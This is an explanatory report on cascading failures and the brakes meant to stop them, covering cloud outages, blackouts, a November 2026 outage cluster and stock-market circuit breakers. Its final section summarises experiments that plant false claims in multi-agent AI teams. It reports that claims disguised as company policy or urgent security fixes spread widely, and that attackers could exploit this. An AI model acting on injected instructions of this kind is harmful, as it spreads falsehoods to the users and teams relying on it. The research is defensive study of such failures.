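Engineers' mistakes and latent defects made up about 45 per cent of the triggers, and surges in demand were also common. Nearly half the incidents had more than one trigger, and none of the listed triggers was an attack. Retry storms were the most common mechanism in the survey, with repeated requests sustaining more than half of the failures. Operators used load shedding to recover in more than 55 per cent of cases. One failure at IBM lasted over three days.

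Those percentages partly reflect how Huang and colleagues chose their cases. They looked for signs such as growing queues, repeated requests and load shedding during recovery, so a failure that ended in some other way was harder to recognise. Companies may also be less willing to publish a detailed report after an attack. The survey's best evidence on frequency is that at least 4 of 15 major AWS outages in about a decade were metastable. This suggests that metastable failures are a substantial minority of major outages at one company, but not that they are common among outages in general.

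Ding Yuan and colleagues avoided part of this problem in *Simple Testing Can Prevent Most Critical Failures* (2014) by choosing failures at random. They studied 198 that users had reported in five widely used programs for storing and processing data. In 48 of these, which they called catastrophic, most or all users lost service or data. They traced 92 per cent of the catastrophic failures to faulty error-handling code, which responded incorrectly to non-fatal errors that the software had already detected.

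About a third of the catastrophic failures came from trivial mistakes in error-handling code. Some handlers were empty, for example, and others contained only a programmer's note to write them later. Yuan and colleagues estimated that simple tests of this code would have exposed the faults behind 58 per cent of the catastrophic failures.

This is some of the best evidence that a small error can become a large failure when a brake doesn't work. But the sample excludes errors that the software handled correctly, since users had nothing to report. The 92 per cent is therefore a share of reported failures, not the rate at which error handling fails.

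### The sizes of blackouts

Blackout records are long enough to study size as well as cause. Benjamin Carreras, David Newman, Ian Dobson and Bruce Poole examined 15 years of North American blackouts in *Evidence for Self-Organized Criticality in a Time Series of Electric Power System Blackouts* (2004). They found that blackout sizes have a heavy-tailed distribution, in which very large events are rare but much more common than many standard statistical models predict.

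Suppose blackouts average 1,000 MW and their sizes follow an exponential distribution, which has a thin tail. Only about one in 8,100 of the blackouts larger than 1,000 MW would exceed 10,000 MW. The share would be one in ten in a heavy-tailed distribution where a tenfold increase in size makes a blackout ten times rarer. The rare large blackouts would then cut off about as much power in total as the many small ones. An average over a few quiet years would miss much of this risk, as it would in the branching model.

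Carreras and colleagues suggested that the grid itself produces this pattern. As demand grows, it uses up the grid's spare capacity and blackouts become more frequent. Engineers then strengthen the grid, until demand catches up again. This cycle keeps the grid close to the point where a disturbance can grow to almost any size. The distribution alone cannot confirm this explanation, because storms also vary widely in size and could produce a heavy tail without any cascade.

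Dobson later used the times of line failures to estimate average propagation, which is λ in the branching model. He treated failures more than an hour apart as separate cascades, and within each cascade he started a new generation after any gap of more than a minute. If 100 first failures lead to 20 in the second generation, 6 in the third and 2 in the fourth, then 28 of the 128 failures were produced by earlier ones. The average propagation is 28/128, or about 0.22. Propagation rises from 0.2 in the first step to 0.33 in the last.

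Dobson found the same pattern in real records from a large utility in the north-western United States. Average propagation was below 1 but higher in later generations than in the first. This fits the idea that each failure uses up slack and makes the next more likely. Still, a storm may bring down two lines within a minute without either failure causing the other, so the method can count failures with a shared cause as propagation.

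Weather remains a major cause of blackouts. POWER's *THE BIG PICTURE (Infographic): Blackouts in 2025* (2026) cites a survey in which 45 per cent of American utility customers had lost power at least once by the middle of 2025, nearly half of them because of extreme weather. POWER also sorted 15 major blackouts from that year by cause. Compared with earlier years, more of them involved voltage control, faulty protection equipment and other problems in running a connected grid. Fifteen cases from one year are too few to establish a trend, but they include blackouts caused by equipment meant to guard against them.

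### Hochstein's conjecture

In *A conjecture on why reliable systems fail*, software reliability engineer Lorin Hochstein proposed that once a system is reliable enough, most of its major incidents will involve either a person's attempt to fix a minor problem or unexpected behaviour by a part whose main purpose is to improve reliability.

Hochstein gave three examples from AWS. In 2012 a program that monitored the health of storage servers had a defect that gradually used up memory. In 2015 healthy storage servers took themselves out of service. In 2017 an engineer investigating a slow billing system accidentally caused a major storage outage. In its introduction to a later interview with him, InfoQ suggested that such failures happen because measures that improve reliability often make a system more complicated. Perrow objected to safety devices for the same reason.

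Recent failures fit the conjecture well. In Surfing Complexity's *Quick thoughts on Azure Regional Outage from July 23, ’26* (2026), Hochstein describes a repair to one optical device in a Microsoft data centre. Software calculated which equipment the repair would affect and wrongly included every optical device carrying traffic out of the building. A safety check approved the work because it considered each device separately, not the effect of isolating them all. Automatic rollback then failed because it needed the connection it was supposed to restore. The outage lasted about five hours.

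The robotaxi company Waymo had a similar problem during a power cut in San Francisco in December 2025. Its cars could treat a dark traffic light as a four-way stop, but as a precaution Waymo had them sometimes request confirmation first, apparently from a remote human operator. The power cut produced so many requests at once that replies came late, and the waiting cars added to the congestion.

The counts above also offer some support for the conjecture. Retries are meant to hide brief faults from users, but they sustained more than half of the failures that Huang and colleagues found. Error-handling code is meant to limit damage, but faults in it led to nearly all of the catastrophic failures that Yuan studied. Neither study was designed to test the conjecture, though, and Hochstein chose his three examples after noticing the pattern.

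Reliability mechanisms could do more good than harm even if the conjecture is true. Suppose a system without protection would have 100 major outages a year. Engineers add mechanisms that prevent 95 of them but cause 10 new ones. The total falls to 15, and the mechanisms cause two-thirds of them. An engineer who read only the incident reports might want to remove the mechanisms, which would bring the total back to 100.

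The part about repairs is difficult to test without knowing how often maintenance is under way anyway. When the American mobile network Verizon failed in January 2026, Hochstein (2026), in *Verizon outage report predictions*, predicted before the company had explained the outage that planned maintenance would prove to be a factor. The last four large telecoms outages he had read about had all involved planned maintenance, but he was also confident that telecoms companies carry out maintenance all the time. If maintenance were under way somewhere in a network 90 per cent of the time, the chance of finding it in all four outages would be 66 per cent even if it had no effect. If it were under way 10 per cent of the time, the chance would be one in 10,000.

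Reports on some of these outages provide better evidence because they trace how maintenance caused the failure. At the Canadian company Rogers in 2022, staff removed a filter during an upgrade, and a flood of routing data crashed the central routers. The change was part of the sixth of seven phases, and Rogers had lowered the risk rating to "low" because the earlier phases had gone well. At the Australian company Optus in 2025, an outage blocked emergency calls during a programme of 18 firewall upgrades, 15 of which had gone smoothly. Maintenance can therefore cause most large outages even if most maintenance is harmless.

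To test the conjecture fairly, researchers would need to list a system's reliability mechanisms before any failure. They could then count the major incidents each mechanism caused and estimate how many it prevented. Without this list, the conjecture is hard to disprove, because almost any part of a mature system helps to keep it running.

### The outages of 12 to 17 November 2026

Hochstein's blog post *Incidents in the news* lists nine prominent incidents within six days:

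| Date | Organisation | Reported cause |
|---|---|---|
| 12 November | Microsoft 365 | Latent defect in gateway servers |
| 13 November | Federal Aviation Administration | Overloaded routers |
| 13 November | Workday, a business software company | Its disaster-recovery site wrote to live databases |
| 13 November | Anthropic, an AI company | Not explained |
| 16 November | United Airlines | Not explained |
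| 16 November | JPMorgan Chase | Software bug |
| 17 November | National Security Agency (NSA) | Security patch, by an official's account |
| 17 November | Apple | Internal update |
| 17 November | Marriott | Unspecified technical problem |

The US government said it had no indication that the outages were linked or that attackers had caused them, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Tech outages are piling up. Could AI make them the new normal?* (2026). Marcus Rogers, who directs a cyber forensics laboratory at Purdue, objected in the Los Angeles Times' *‘It’s not fine’* that a company cannot rule out an attack before it knows what went wrong.

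In WGCU's *What's going on with all the tech outages?* (2026), Chris Krebs, a former head of the US cybersecurity agency, gave more specific reasons for doubting that an attack was the cause. Criminals who lock a company's computers demand a ransom, and the disruption usually lasts much longer than the hour and a half at United. A destructive attack by a government would also last longer, while spies would try not to cause an outage. His argument makes the familiar kinds of attack unlikely, though it doesn't cover an attacker who was only testing a method.

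The best-supported connection between the outages is indirect. AI tools have been finding software flaws faster than before, and organisations are hurrying to fix them before attackers use them. In October researchers used AI to find serious flaws in PHP, a programming language that runs many websites. Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, said that some systems, including at the NSA, had not restarted properly after the resulting patches. The agency itself mentioned only scheduled routine maintenance.

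Krebs found no evidence of a common patch, but thought several of the outages probably shared this wider pressure. He said the teams that install patches cannot always keep up with the rate at which AI finds flaws. Gunter Ollmann of the security company Cobalt makes a similar point in TechRadar's *Yes, it's been the worst week of major outages for 13 years* (2026). He says that a few months earlier, security teams would have spent longer testing updates and would have introduced them gradually. That extra time provided slack, but keeping it is now dangerous because attackers have AI tools.

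The evidence for individual outages is much weaker. Hochstein notes that the NSA outage is the only one of the nine that reporters have explicitly tied to patching. The two largest outages fit the explanation poorly, because Microsoft began releasing its faulty change in July, three months before the PHP alert, and the air traffic failure began during a long programme to replace copper lines.

**Clustering in time.** T. J. Marlin, who runs a technology company, told the Los Angeles Times that pure coincidence was "statistically improbable" and pointed to a shared supplier, update or dependency. Whether he is right depends on how often such outages normally happen. If they occur independently and average three a week, a given week has about a 0.4 per cent chance of nine or more, so two or three of the 676 weeks in 13 years should be this bad by chance alone. If the average is one a week, the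 chance of even one such week in 13 years is less than one in a thousand.

There is no agreed figure for the average, because it depends on which outages count. After several outages had made the news, reporters were probably more willing to cover a hotel chain's sign-in problem that they would have ignored a month earlier. People also chose the six-day period after seeing what happened in it. In *All Those Glitches and the Law of Truly Large Numbers*, econjared concludes that the cluster was probably a coincidence, since unlikely events will happen somewhere given enough opportunities, but warns that the outages may not have been independent.

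TechRadar reports that, by the researcher Rohit Krishnan's count, this is the worst run of outages since August 2013. AI was not finding software flaws in bulk in 2013, so a bad run can happen without a rush to patch. Downdetector received nearly 6 million American complaints in the seven days to 16 November, more than in any other week of the previous year. But the number of services with problems was not a record, which suggests that a few very large outages produced many of the complaints.

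A shared pressure can also produce a cluster of outages without any outage causing another. If hurried patching raised the average from two outages a week to four, weeks with nine or more would become about 90 times as likely, even though each outage had its own cause. An increase in attacks or in demand would have the same effect, so the cluster alone is not enough to identify the cause.

Researchers could test the effect of patching by comparing how often systems fail in the days after a patch with how often they fail at other times. They would have to allow for how often each system is patched, because a system patched every few days will nearly always have been patched shortly before it fails.

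## Studies of trading halts as brakes

Stock exchanges offer a much better test of brakes than incident counts. They publish the price fall at which trading will stop, record each halt to the second, and change their rules on known dates. Researchers can therefore see what traders did before and after a halt, and compare different designs. But market-wide halts are rare, and researchers can't observe how the same day would have gone without one.

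### The 1987 crash and the first market-wide halts

On 19 October 1987 the Dow Jones index of 30 large American companies fell 508 points, or 22.6 per cent, according to IEX's *Price discovery during market wide circuit breakers part 1*. Part of the selling came from portfolio insurance, which large investors used to limit their losses. A program calculated how much an investor could safely hold in shares, and that amount fell as prices fell.

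Suppose a fund has $100 million and must not drop below $80 million. It keeps three times the difference, $60 million, in shares. If share prices fall 10 per cent, the fund loses $6 million and the difference shrinks to $14 million. Its limit for shares is now $42 million, but it still holds $54 million, so it sells $12 million. When many funds do this at once, their sales lower the price and their programs respond by selling more. If each fall causes another half its size, an initial drop of 4 per cent grows to a total of 8 per cent.

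A presidential task force under Nicholas Brady investigated the October 1987 crash. It observed that breakdowns during the crash had acted as crude brakes on trading, and argued for planned halts in place of "the unavoidable circuit breakers of chaos and system failure". The *Report of the Market-Wide Circuit Breaker (“MWCB”) Working Group* (2021), a review by US exchanges with advisers from trading firms, quotes this passage and describes what the exchanges did next.

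In 1988 the exchanges agreed to stop trading for an hour if the Dow fell 250 points in a day and for two hours if it fell 400. Those were falls of 12 and 19 per cent at the time, but the percentages shrank as the index rose. They raised the thresholds to 350 and 550 points in January 1997. Even so, the first halt came after a fall of only 4.54 per cent, at 2:36 p.m. on 27 October 1997. Trading resumed half an hour later, the Dow fell another 200 points in 24 minutes, and the second halt closed the market for the day.

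SEC staff later pointed out that the market had fallen that far on 11 earlier days since 1945, and they found little evidence of a shortage of buyers. By that standard, the first halt was unnecessary. The exchanges switched to thresholds of 10, 20 and 30 per cent in 1998, and lowered them after the flash crash of 2010 did not trigger a market-wide halt.

### The current US rules

Since 2012 the thresholds have depended on how far the S&P 500 index falls below its previous close:

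| Fall in the S&P 500 | Effect |
|---|---|
| 7% | Trading stops for 15 minutes, unless it is 3:25 p.m. or later |
| 13% | Trading stops for another 15 minutes, with the same exception |
| 20% | Trading stops for the rest of the day |

Each of the 15-minute halts can happen only once a day, and traders know in advance the exact index levels that trigger them. When the index fell by as much as 3.8 per cent on 5 November 2026, Lanz reported in *S&P 500 Plunges, Wall Street Fears Circuit Breaker* that the first halt would come at 7,150.41 points.

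*The Determinants of ETF Trading Pauses on August 24th, 2015* (Gerig and Murphy, 2016), a study for the SEC, describes limit up–limit down, a separate brake for individual securities. Nobody may trade a security outside a band around its reference price, which is usually the average price over the last five minutes. The band is generally 5 per cent either way for large companies and 10 per cent for smaller ones. If the lowest offer to sell stays at the bottom of the band, or the highest bid stays at the top, for more than 15 seconds, every US trading venue pauses trading in that security for at least five minutes.

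The two brakes measure different things. A share that fell steadily by 3 per cent every five minutes would not trip its band, because the reference price would fall with it. If the whole market fell at that rate, it would reach the 7 per cent threshold within 15 minutes.

### 24 August 2015

On the morning of 24 August 2015, halts in individual securities disrupted the pricing of exchange-traded funds, which hold a collection of shares and trade like a share themselves. Dealers normally keep a fund's price close to the value of its holdings by buying whichever is cheaper and selling the other, so they need prices for both.

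Before the market opened, the E-mini, the main futures contract on the S&P 500, had already fallen to its overnight limit of 5 per cent below Friday's close, according to the SEC's *Equity Market Volatility on August 24, 2015* (2015). Safeguards on the New York Stock Exchange then delayed the opening of many shares. InvestmentNews' *SEC report revisits sting of unsolved Aug. 24 market slide* reports that nearly half of the funds' underlying securities did not start trading there at the open. Dealers could not tell what the funds were worth, and fund prices fell sharply.

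There were 1,278 trading halts that day. An SEC economist quoted in InvestmentNews' *ETF scrutiny continues after chaos of Aug. 24* attributed more than 80 per cent of them to exchange-traded products. The Trade's *Market opening failures increased summer volatility* puts the number of those products at 327, so each must have halted more than three times on average.

Gerig and Murphy compared the funds that paused with those that did not. Funds with the largest surges in trading were seven times as likely to pause as those with the smallest, and funds that lost the most waiting orders were five times as likely as those that lost the fewest. Funds that moved most closely with the S&P 500 were 21 times as likely to pause as those that moved with it least. These pauses were mostly responses to real pressure, probably from investors trying to leave the whole market quickly. A fund's size and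 usual trading volume did not predict whether it would pause.

Reopening trading was the harder part. NYSE Arca, the exchange that listed many of the funds, limited how far a price could move in the auction that ended each halt. Financial Advisor's *NYSE Arca rules partly responsible for August ETF rout, SEC says* reports the SEC staff's finding that these limits slowed the recovery and may have caused more halts. The price bands were twice as wide in the first 15 minutes of trading as later. If each halt let a price move by only one band, a fund could fall by 30 per cent in four early steps of up to 10 per cent, but would need eight later steps of up to 5 per cent to climb back.

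The fund industry's association, ICI, thought the halts had worked and blamed reopening rules that differed between exchanges. NYSE's *Strengthening U.S. equity* set out remedies including wider limits on reopening prices and halts that lengthen automatically when buyers and sellers cannot agree on a price within those limits.

March 2020 provided a partial test of that remedy, because NYSE Arca and Cboe had introduced automatic extensions by then and Nasdaq had not. The MWCB Working Group found that funds without automatic extensions were more likely to pause again within five minutes of reopening and within 30. The comparison is imperfect because the exchanges list different funds, but it covers the same days.

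### China, January 2016

China introduced market-wide halts on the first trading day of 2016. A move of 5 per cent in the CSI 300, an index of large Chinese companies, stopped trading for 15 minutes, and a move of 7 per cent stopped it for the day.

The CFA Institute's *China's Circuit Breaker* (2016) puts the first halt at about 1:13 p.m. on that first day, 4 January. When trading resumed, losses reached 7 per cent in seven minutes, according to Bloomberg's *China's seven-minute selling frenzy that shook global markets* (2016). A broker told Bloomberg that investors had "rushed to the door" because they expected further falls. On 7 January the market reached the second threshold after 14 minutes of trading, according to the World Economic Forum's *What just happened to China's stock markets?* (2016).

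The regulator suspended the rule that night. It said the halts had not had the expected effect and had instead amplified volatility, according to BOFIT (2016), a research institute at the Bank of Finland. Wang, Kim and colleagues (2025) studied prices, volatility and traders' behaviour on the two days, and also concluded in *Unintended consequences of market-wide circuit breakers in China* that the halts had failed.

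### March 2020

As COVID-19 spread, the S&P 500 fell far enough to stop the US market four times in eight trading days. The MWCB Working Group gives these figures:

| Date | Halt began | Lowest point of the day | Close |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9 March | 9:34:13 a.m. | −8.0% | −7.6% |
| 12 March | 9:35:44 a.m. | −9.6% | −9.5% |
| 16 March | 9:30:01 a.m. | −12.2% | −12.0% |
| 18 March | 12:56:17 p.m. | −9.8% | −5.2% |

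The halt mechanism worked well. Trading in more than 9,000 securities stopped promptly each time, and every S&P 500 share was trading again within 15 minutes of the end of the halt. The main gap was in futures, where staff at the Chicago Mercantile Exchange stopped trading by hand after hearing the announcement on a conference call. This took about a minute, and traders exchanged about 4,400 contracts across the four halts before futures trading stopped.

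The Working Group concluded that the halts appeared to calm the market without causing harm. Quoted prices did move less from second to second after trading resumed. But three of the halts began within six minutes of the opening, and the group describes the first 15 minutes as often the most volatile of the day, so prices would probably have become steadier even without a halt. The group's members were also reviewing rules that they had helped write or that they traded under.

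### The magnet effect

The magnet effect arises when traders sell sooner because a halt is near, since their selling makes the halt more likely.

Chen, Petukhov and colleagues (2024), in *The Dark Side of Circuit Breakers*, explain why investors sell before a trading halt, using a model in which investors disagree about what shares are worth. Optimists borrow money to buy more shares. The risk is tolerable while the market is open because they can sell as soon as prices drop, but they cannot sell during a halt. An optimist with $100 of savings and $100 of borrowed money in shares would lose all the savings if the market reopened at half the price. Optimists therefore sell shares before the halt to repay their loans, and the only buyers are more cautious investors, who will pay less.

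Investors can foresee this, so the price starts to fall before it reaches the threshold. Suppose the shares would trade at $98 if a halt were impossible and at $92 if one were certain. News that raises the chance of a halt from 20 to 50 per cent then lowers the price by about $1.80, in addition to the direct effect of the news. The lower price is closer to the threshold, so the chance of a halt rises again. In the model, volatility and trading both increase sharply as the price nears the threshold. In an earlier version of the paper, Chen, Petukhov and Wang (2017) concluded that having a circuit breaker makes the market more likely to reach the price that triggers it.

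The published paper reports that market data support these predictions. According to MIT Sloan, the researchers tested them on S&P 500 futures from 2013 to 2020, using a measure of how close the market was to the next halt. Any such test is difficult because a market close to a halt has already fallen a long way, and large falls usually raise volatility whether or not a halt is near.

Studies of China give similar but less consistent results. In *The magnet effect of circuit breakers and its interactions with price limits*, Wong, Kong and Li present evidence of a magnet effect on share returns. In *Intraday price jumps, market liquidity, and the magnet effect of circuit breakers*, Jian, Zhu and colleagues (2020) found that sudden price jumps in Chinese index futures became more likely when a halt was imminent, but neither volatility nor the chance of a price fall rose.

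The exchanges found no magnet effect in March 2020. The World Federation of Exchanges, their global industry group, found that traders tended to hold back before the halts. The MWCB Working Group noted that the index fell 6.07 per cent on 11 March before rising again, and that on the other four days it stopped falling at levels unrelated to 7 or 13 per cent.

The levels at which the market stopped falling are weak evidence about the magnet effect, because the effect concerns how quickly prices approach a threshold, and prices can keep falling after they cross it. Three of the four halts are also poor tests, because futures had already reached their 5 per cent limit overnight, so bad news was enough to explain a 7 per cent fall at the opening. Prices approached the threshold gradually only on 18 March. Shortly before that halt, the orders waiting at the best prices were about as large as in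 January for most groups of securities, which does not suggest a rush to sell. However, prices were more volatile than usual, and this evidence covers only one afternoon.

Part of the disagreement may come from how long each halt could keep traders from selling. Chinese traders who waited after the first halt risked being unable to sell until the next day, whereas American traders near the 7 per cent threshold faced a 15-minute wait. The risk of a longer closure may also help explain October 1997, when the second halt closed the market. The exchanges later suspected that the prospect of closure had added to the selling. The Working Group therefore drew no conclusion about the 20 per cent threshold, which ends the day's trading and which the US market has not reached since the current rules took effect.

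### Separating the effect of the halt from the day

Trading halts happen on extreme days, so comparing the market before and after one is misleading. An exceptionally volatile hour is usually followed by a calmer one even without a halt, which makes the halt look more useful than it is. Comparing days with halts to ordinary days has the opposite bias and makes halts look harmful, because the bad news that caused the halt also affects the rest of the day.

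Researchers could instead compare days when the market just reached a threshold with days when it just missed, but such days are rare. The Working Group's data from the years after the price bands came in include only five days when the S&P 500 fell by 6 per cent or more, and trading halted on four of them. *The magnet effect of price limits* (Dong, Chen and colleagues, 2025) covers six countries but includes only nine halts from March 2020. A magnet effect would also change trading on the near-miss days, since traders would have seen the halt approaching.

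The US rules allow another comparison, because a 7 per cent fall halts trading only if it happens before 3:25 p.m. On a day when the market is down 6.5 per cent, selling should ease at 3:25 if fear of a halt is driving it, but not change if the cause is bad news. Such afternoons are very rare, but futures and single securities could provide similar tests wherever a brake switches on or off at a fixed time.

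Where evidence on halts is lacking, researchers have relied largely on theory. The MIT Golub Center for Finance and Policy notes that in most models, halts do more harm than uninterrupted trading because they delay prices from reflecting new information. In *Circuit breakers and market runs*, Bongaerts, De Luca and Van Achter (2024) start from a case where a halt may help, in which investors sell mainly because they expect others to sell, as in a bank run. They call circuit breakers "ill-understood and understudied". Exchange rules in a 2022 SEC document call for exchanges to send the agency an analysis of any market-wide halt, which would add to the evidence if researchers could see it.

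### Which designs the evidence favours

The clearest difference between the halts that worked tolerably and those that did not is the distance between thresholds.

| Market | First two thresholds | Gap, in percentage points | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| US, October 1997 | 350 and 550 points (4.5% and 7.1%) | 2.6 | Reached both in one afternoon |
| China, January 2016 | 5% and 7% | 2 | Reached both on each of two days |
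| US, March 2020 | 7% and 13% | 6 | Reached the first on four days, never the second |
| South Korea, 28 July 2026 | 8% and 15% | 7 | Reached the first; closed down 10.8% |

The Korean thresholds come from Xinhua's *S. Korea triggers circuit breaker on KOSPI amid big tech sell-offs* (2026), and the closing figure comes from Korea JoongAng Daily's *Policy failure is behind roller coaster market*.

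A narrow gap between thresholds would cause trouble even without a magnet effect, because a market that has just fallen 5 per cent can easily fall another two. If the US had set its second threshold at 9 per cent in March 2020, two points below the first, and closed the market there, trading would have ended early on three of the four days. On 18 March, investors would have been locked in at a loss of 9 per cent, whereas the market actually recovered to close down 5.2 per cent.

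The height of the first threshold also matters, and it should adjust to the market. The 1988 thresholds were fixed numbers of points, so they became too sensitive as the Dow rose. In September 2026 the Korea Exchange opened an evening market with few buyers and sellers, and its brakes on individual shares tripped 1,637 times in four hours, about four times as often as in that day's regular session. Korea JoongAng Daily's *KRX after-hours market triggers volatility brakes 1,600 times on debut* attributes this to thin trading, which let small orders move prices sharply. Overall volatility was lower than during the day, so many of these halts were probably unnecessary. *Price Dynamics with Circuit Breakers* proposes basing the threshold on volatility rather than price. This weakens the magnet effect in its model, but no market-wide halt described here has tested the idea.

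The evidence on length is much weaker. China and the US both used 15-minute halts, with very different results. South Korea also has a five-minute halt, called a sidecar, that stops only trading by programs. *Korea's sidecar system faces test as triggers hit record high* (Lee, 2026) counts 72 sidecars on the country's two main markets by late July and reports complaints that shares often kept falling until the market-wide halt. *Do Korea's sidecars still work?* (Im, 2026) puts the total at 81 by 23 September. But *Tech rout triggers trading halt for KOSPI stocks for 20 minutes* (The Korea Times, 2026) counts only nine market-wide halts by mid-October, so most sidecars did not lead to one. The sidecars may have helped, or the price moves may have been about to end anyway.

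A halt should cover everything that traders use to price the same assets. In August 2015 funds traded while many of the shares they held did not. In March 2020 futures hit their 5 per cent limit overnight, which hid how far shares were likely to fall at the opening. The exchange has since raised that limit to 7 per cent, and futures now resume trading five minutes before shares to provide a guide to prices. Coordination also makes markets depend on a shared source, because every market-wide halt relies on one company's calculation of the S&P 500. The Working Group called this a single point of failure and wanted an independent organisation to duplicate the calculation.

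Orders build up during a halt, and Korean critics of the sidecar argue that these orders flood the market when the halt ends. An auction reduces this problem by collecting the orders and matching them at a single price. The best-supported improvement after August 2015 is to extend the auction and widen its price range when the orders do not match.

### Machines that do not anticipate a halt

The magnet effect requires someone who can foresee the halt and gain by acting first. The current in a wire does not rise because a fuse is about to blow, and an ordinary server does not send more requests because a software circuit breaker is close to its threshold. Engineers therefore have little reason to worry about a magnet effect in such systems, but they may have to consider it where people or adaptive programs can observe the limit. Customers might, for example, rush to submit work before a quota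 runs out.

The lessons about coordination and reopening apply more directly to other automated systems because they do not depend on traders anticipating a halt. Orders that build up during a halt resemble the backlog that overwhelmed Microsoft's servers as they restarted. A brake that stops only some of the connected parts can leave the others working with missing information.

A market halt can be short because people use the time to reconsider, but a brake on a faulty program such as Knight Capital's router has to stay on until somebody has found and removed the fault, so its length can't be based on the length of market halts.

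## Experiments and incidents with AI agents

AI agents built on language models communicate in ordinary text. Unlike a server, which can only queue, answer or drop a repeated request, an agent that receives a false statement may repeat it, build on it or correct it. Researchers have started to measure which of these happens by planting an error in a small team of agents and tracking how the agents respond.

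### How agents become coupled

The most direct link is that one agent's output becomes another's input. Xie, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *From Spark to Fire*, studied six widely used software frameworks for building teams of agents, which arrange these links in three ways:

- **Chain (LangChain, MetaGPT).** Agents with roles such as product manager, architect, engineer and reviewer work in a fixed order, and each reads the work of those before it.
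- **Star (CrewAI, LangGraph).** A manager gives tasks to workers and collects their results.
- **Mesh (AutoGen, CAMEL).** All the agents read and write in one shared conversation.

Agents also share tools and memory, so one agent's work can reach others through a common file or code repository, even if they never exchange messages. Many run on the same model too, which is the common-mode connection behind the shared shock in Nagaraj and Lee's fleet model. These agents may each make the same error separately, without passing it to one another.

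In a team of AI agents, as in other automated systems, less slack means tighter coupling. The team has some slack if a person reads each piece of work before the next agent uses it, but almost none if agents read each other's output within seconds.

*Systemic Risks of Interacting AI* uses scenarios to explore what such links could do in a large population. In one, AI agents that trade electricity follow one another and make the market volatile. In another, agents in a welfare system end up scoring citizens, although nobody designed them to. Scenarios like these suggest which failures to look for but don't show how often they would happen.

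### Planted errors in small teams

To imitate an ordinary mistake, Xie and colleagues put a plausible but outdated notice about a data source into the standing instructions of one agent in a team of three or four. At every step, they measured the share of agents whose output repeated or relied on the notice. Agents that rejected it did not count towards this share.

In five of the six frameworks, the error reached every agent in every run. In the sixth, LangChain, it reached 89 per cent of agents on average. Some teams included a reviewer, but this did not reliably stop the error. The way a team was arranged mainly affected how fast the error spread. In a chain it passed from one agent to the next, while in a shared conversation it reached every agent within three steps.

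In teams with a manager, the spread of an error depended more on where it started. An error planted in the manager reached all the agents, but one planted in a worker reached only 16 per cent of them in CrewAI and 10 per cent in LangGraph. A manager that ignores a worker's mistake acts as a brake, but it can also spread its own mistakes to the whole team.

These results also depend on how authoritative the error appeared. Agents generally treat their standing instructions as reliable. When Xie and colleagues instead inserted a false claim as a plain message, it rarely reached the team's final product. The rate was close to zero in most settings, but 47 per cent for MetaGPT on mathematical problems. When they presented the claim as company policy or an urgent security fix, it reached the final product in 77 to 100 per cent of runs in five frameworks, and in 32 to 52 per cent in CrewAI.

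Agents therefore stop many errors that carry no sign of authority. An attacker can add such a sign on purpose, but an honest mistake has one only by chance, for example when someone forgets to update an agent's instructions.

Asking each agent to review its own output gave little protection against disguised false claims. In the three frameworks where Xie and colleagues tested this, teams kept the plain false claim out of the final product in at least 73 per cent of runs, but kept out the disguised versions in at most 19 per cent. A separate program that checked every statement and sent false ones back for correction prevented 89 to 94 per cent of infections on average, depending on how strictly it checked. When the program still checked statements but no longer blocked false ones, it prevented only 3 per cent, compared with 2 per cent for no protection. Knight Capital's unread error emails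 failed for the same reason, because they reported an error without stopping it.

Xie and colleagues also found that a correction at the second step came after one round of contaminated work, while a correction at the sixth came after almost four. This is nearly true by definition, because contaminated work builds up until somebody intervenes. It does not show that agents resist late corrections more than early ones.

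**A threshold for growth.** Xie and colleagues fitted a simple model to the spread of a meaningless codeword through teams of five agents. In the model, β is the chance that an agent picks up the codeword from another agent in one round, and δ is the chance that it drops the codeword. The codeword spreads at first if β × ρ is greater than δ, where ρ (the spectral radius) measures how densely the agents read one another. When all five read each other, ρ is 4. The fitted β was 0.37, so β × ρ was 1.48, far above the fitted δ of 0.025.

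This test is misleading for a one-way chain. ρ is zero because nothing an agent sends comes back to it, so the formula predicts no growth. But an error can still pass from one end of the chain to the other. The fitted β was 0.92, and the codeword reached 92 per cent of the agents. Xie and colleagues describe the threshold as a rough guide for early analysis, not a guarantee of safety.

### Shared errors and errors at one agent

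An error in material that all the agents in a team read does far more damage than an error given to one of them. *From Local Errors to System Failures* (Yu, Lu and colleagues, 2026) tested this with three open Qwen models in six kinds of team. The teams answered questions that require facts from several documents. The researchers ran each question with and without an added error, keeping all other settings the same.

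An error in the shared input lowered accuracy by an average of 16 to 27 percentage points across the six kinds of team, depending on the model, while an error given to one agent lowered it by only about 2 to 4 points. Even the most accurate model lost 21 to 33 points to shared errors. Team structure also mattered. With one of the smaller models, accuracy fell from 38 to 8 per cent in a mesh, but only from 34 to 28 per cent in a team that worked in rounds of feedback.

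If deployed agents behave the same way, stopping them from messaging each other will do little about a bad document they all read. They would need different sources, or a check on the document before any of them received it.

Yu and colleagues also tried to predict how far errors would spread. They measured how much a change in each agent's input altered its output, and combined these measurements along the links between agents. For example, if one agent passes on 0.6 of a change and the next passes on 0.5, together they pass on 0.3. If the change can reach the final answer by two routes, the method adds the two contributions. The method tracks four kinds of error together, including false facts and irrelevant content, because one kind can lead to another.

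The rank correlation between predicted and measured spread averaged 0.84 across the three models, where 1 would mean that the method ranked every case correctly. A method that ignored the links between agents and related the original error directly to the final answer averaged only 0.47. This is good evidence that a team's structure helps determine how far an error spreads. Leveson's approach to accidents calls for this kind of advance prediction.

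The method predicted the amount of spread less well. On a scale from 0 to 1, it was typically wrong by 0.22 to 0.24, compared with 0.25 to 0.26 for the simpler method. An AI model also scored the errors. Yu and colleagues checked the reliability of such scoring, but they say the check does not validate the scores behind these predictions.

In a further test, Yu and colleagues disabled one agent and tried to identify it from the team's behaviour. They found the right agent 43 per cent of the time by looking for the largest local change, and 77 per cent of the time when they also allowed for changes that an agent had inherited from others. The first visible symptom can be some distance from the fault, as engineers also found in the cloud outages.

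### When later agents correct earlier ones

Errors can also shrink as they pass from agent to agent. In *Hallucination Cascade*, Jamshidi, Moradi Dakhel and colleagues (2026) asked chains of agents about ten subjects, including photosynthesis, black holes and the Roman Empire. They ran 250 chains of two agents and 250 of three, using GPT-5.3, DeepSeek-V3 and Llama 3 70B. Each agent saw the question and all the earlier answers. They split every answer into separate claims and gave the answer a hallucination score from 0 to 1, with higher scores meaning more unsupported or false content.

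In chains of three agents, the average score fell from 0.42 at the first agent to 0.27 at the last, and in chains of two it fell from 0.41 to 0.35. The researchers also traced claims from one answer to the next. Agents corrected 35 per cent of these claims, weakened the errors in 19 per cent, left 21 per cent wrong, made 7 per cent worse and deleted 11 per cent.

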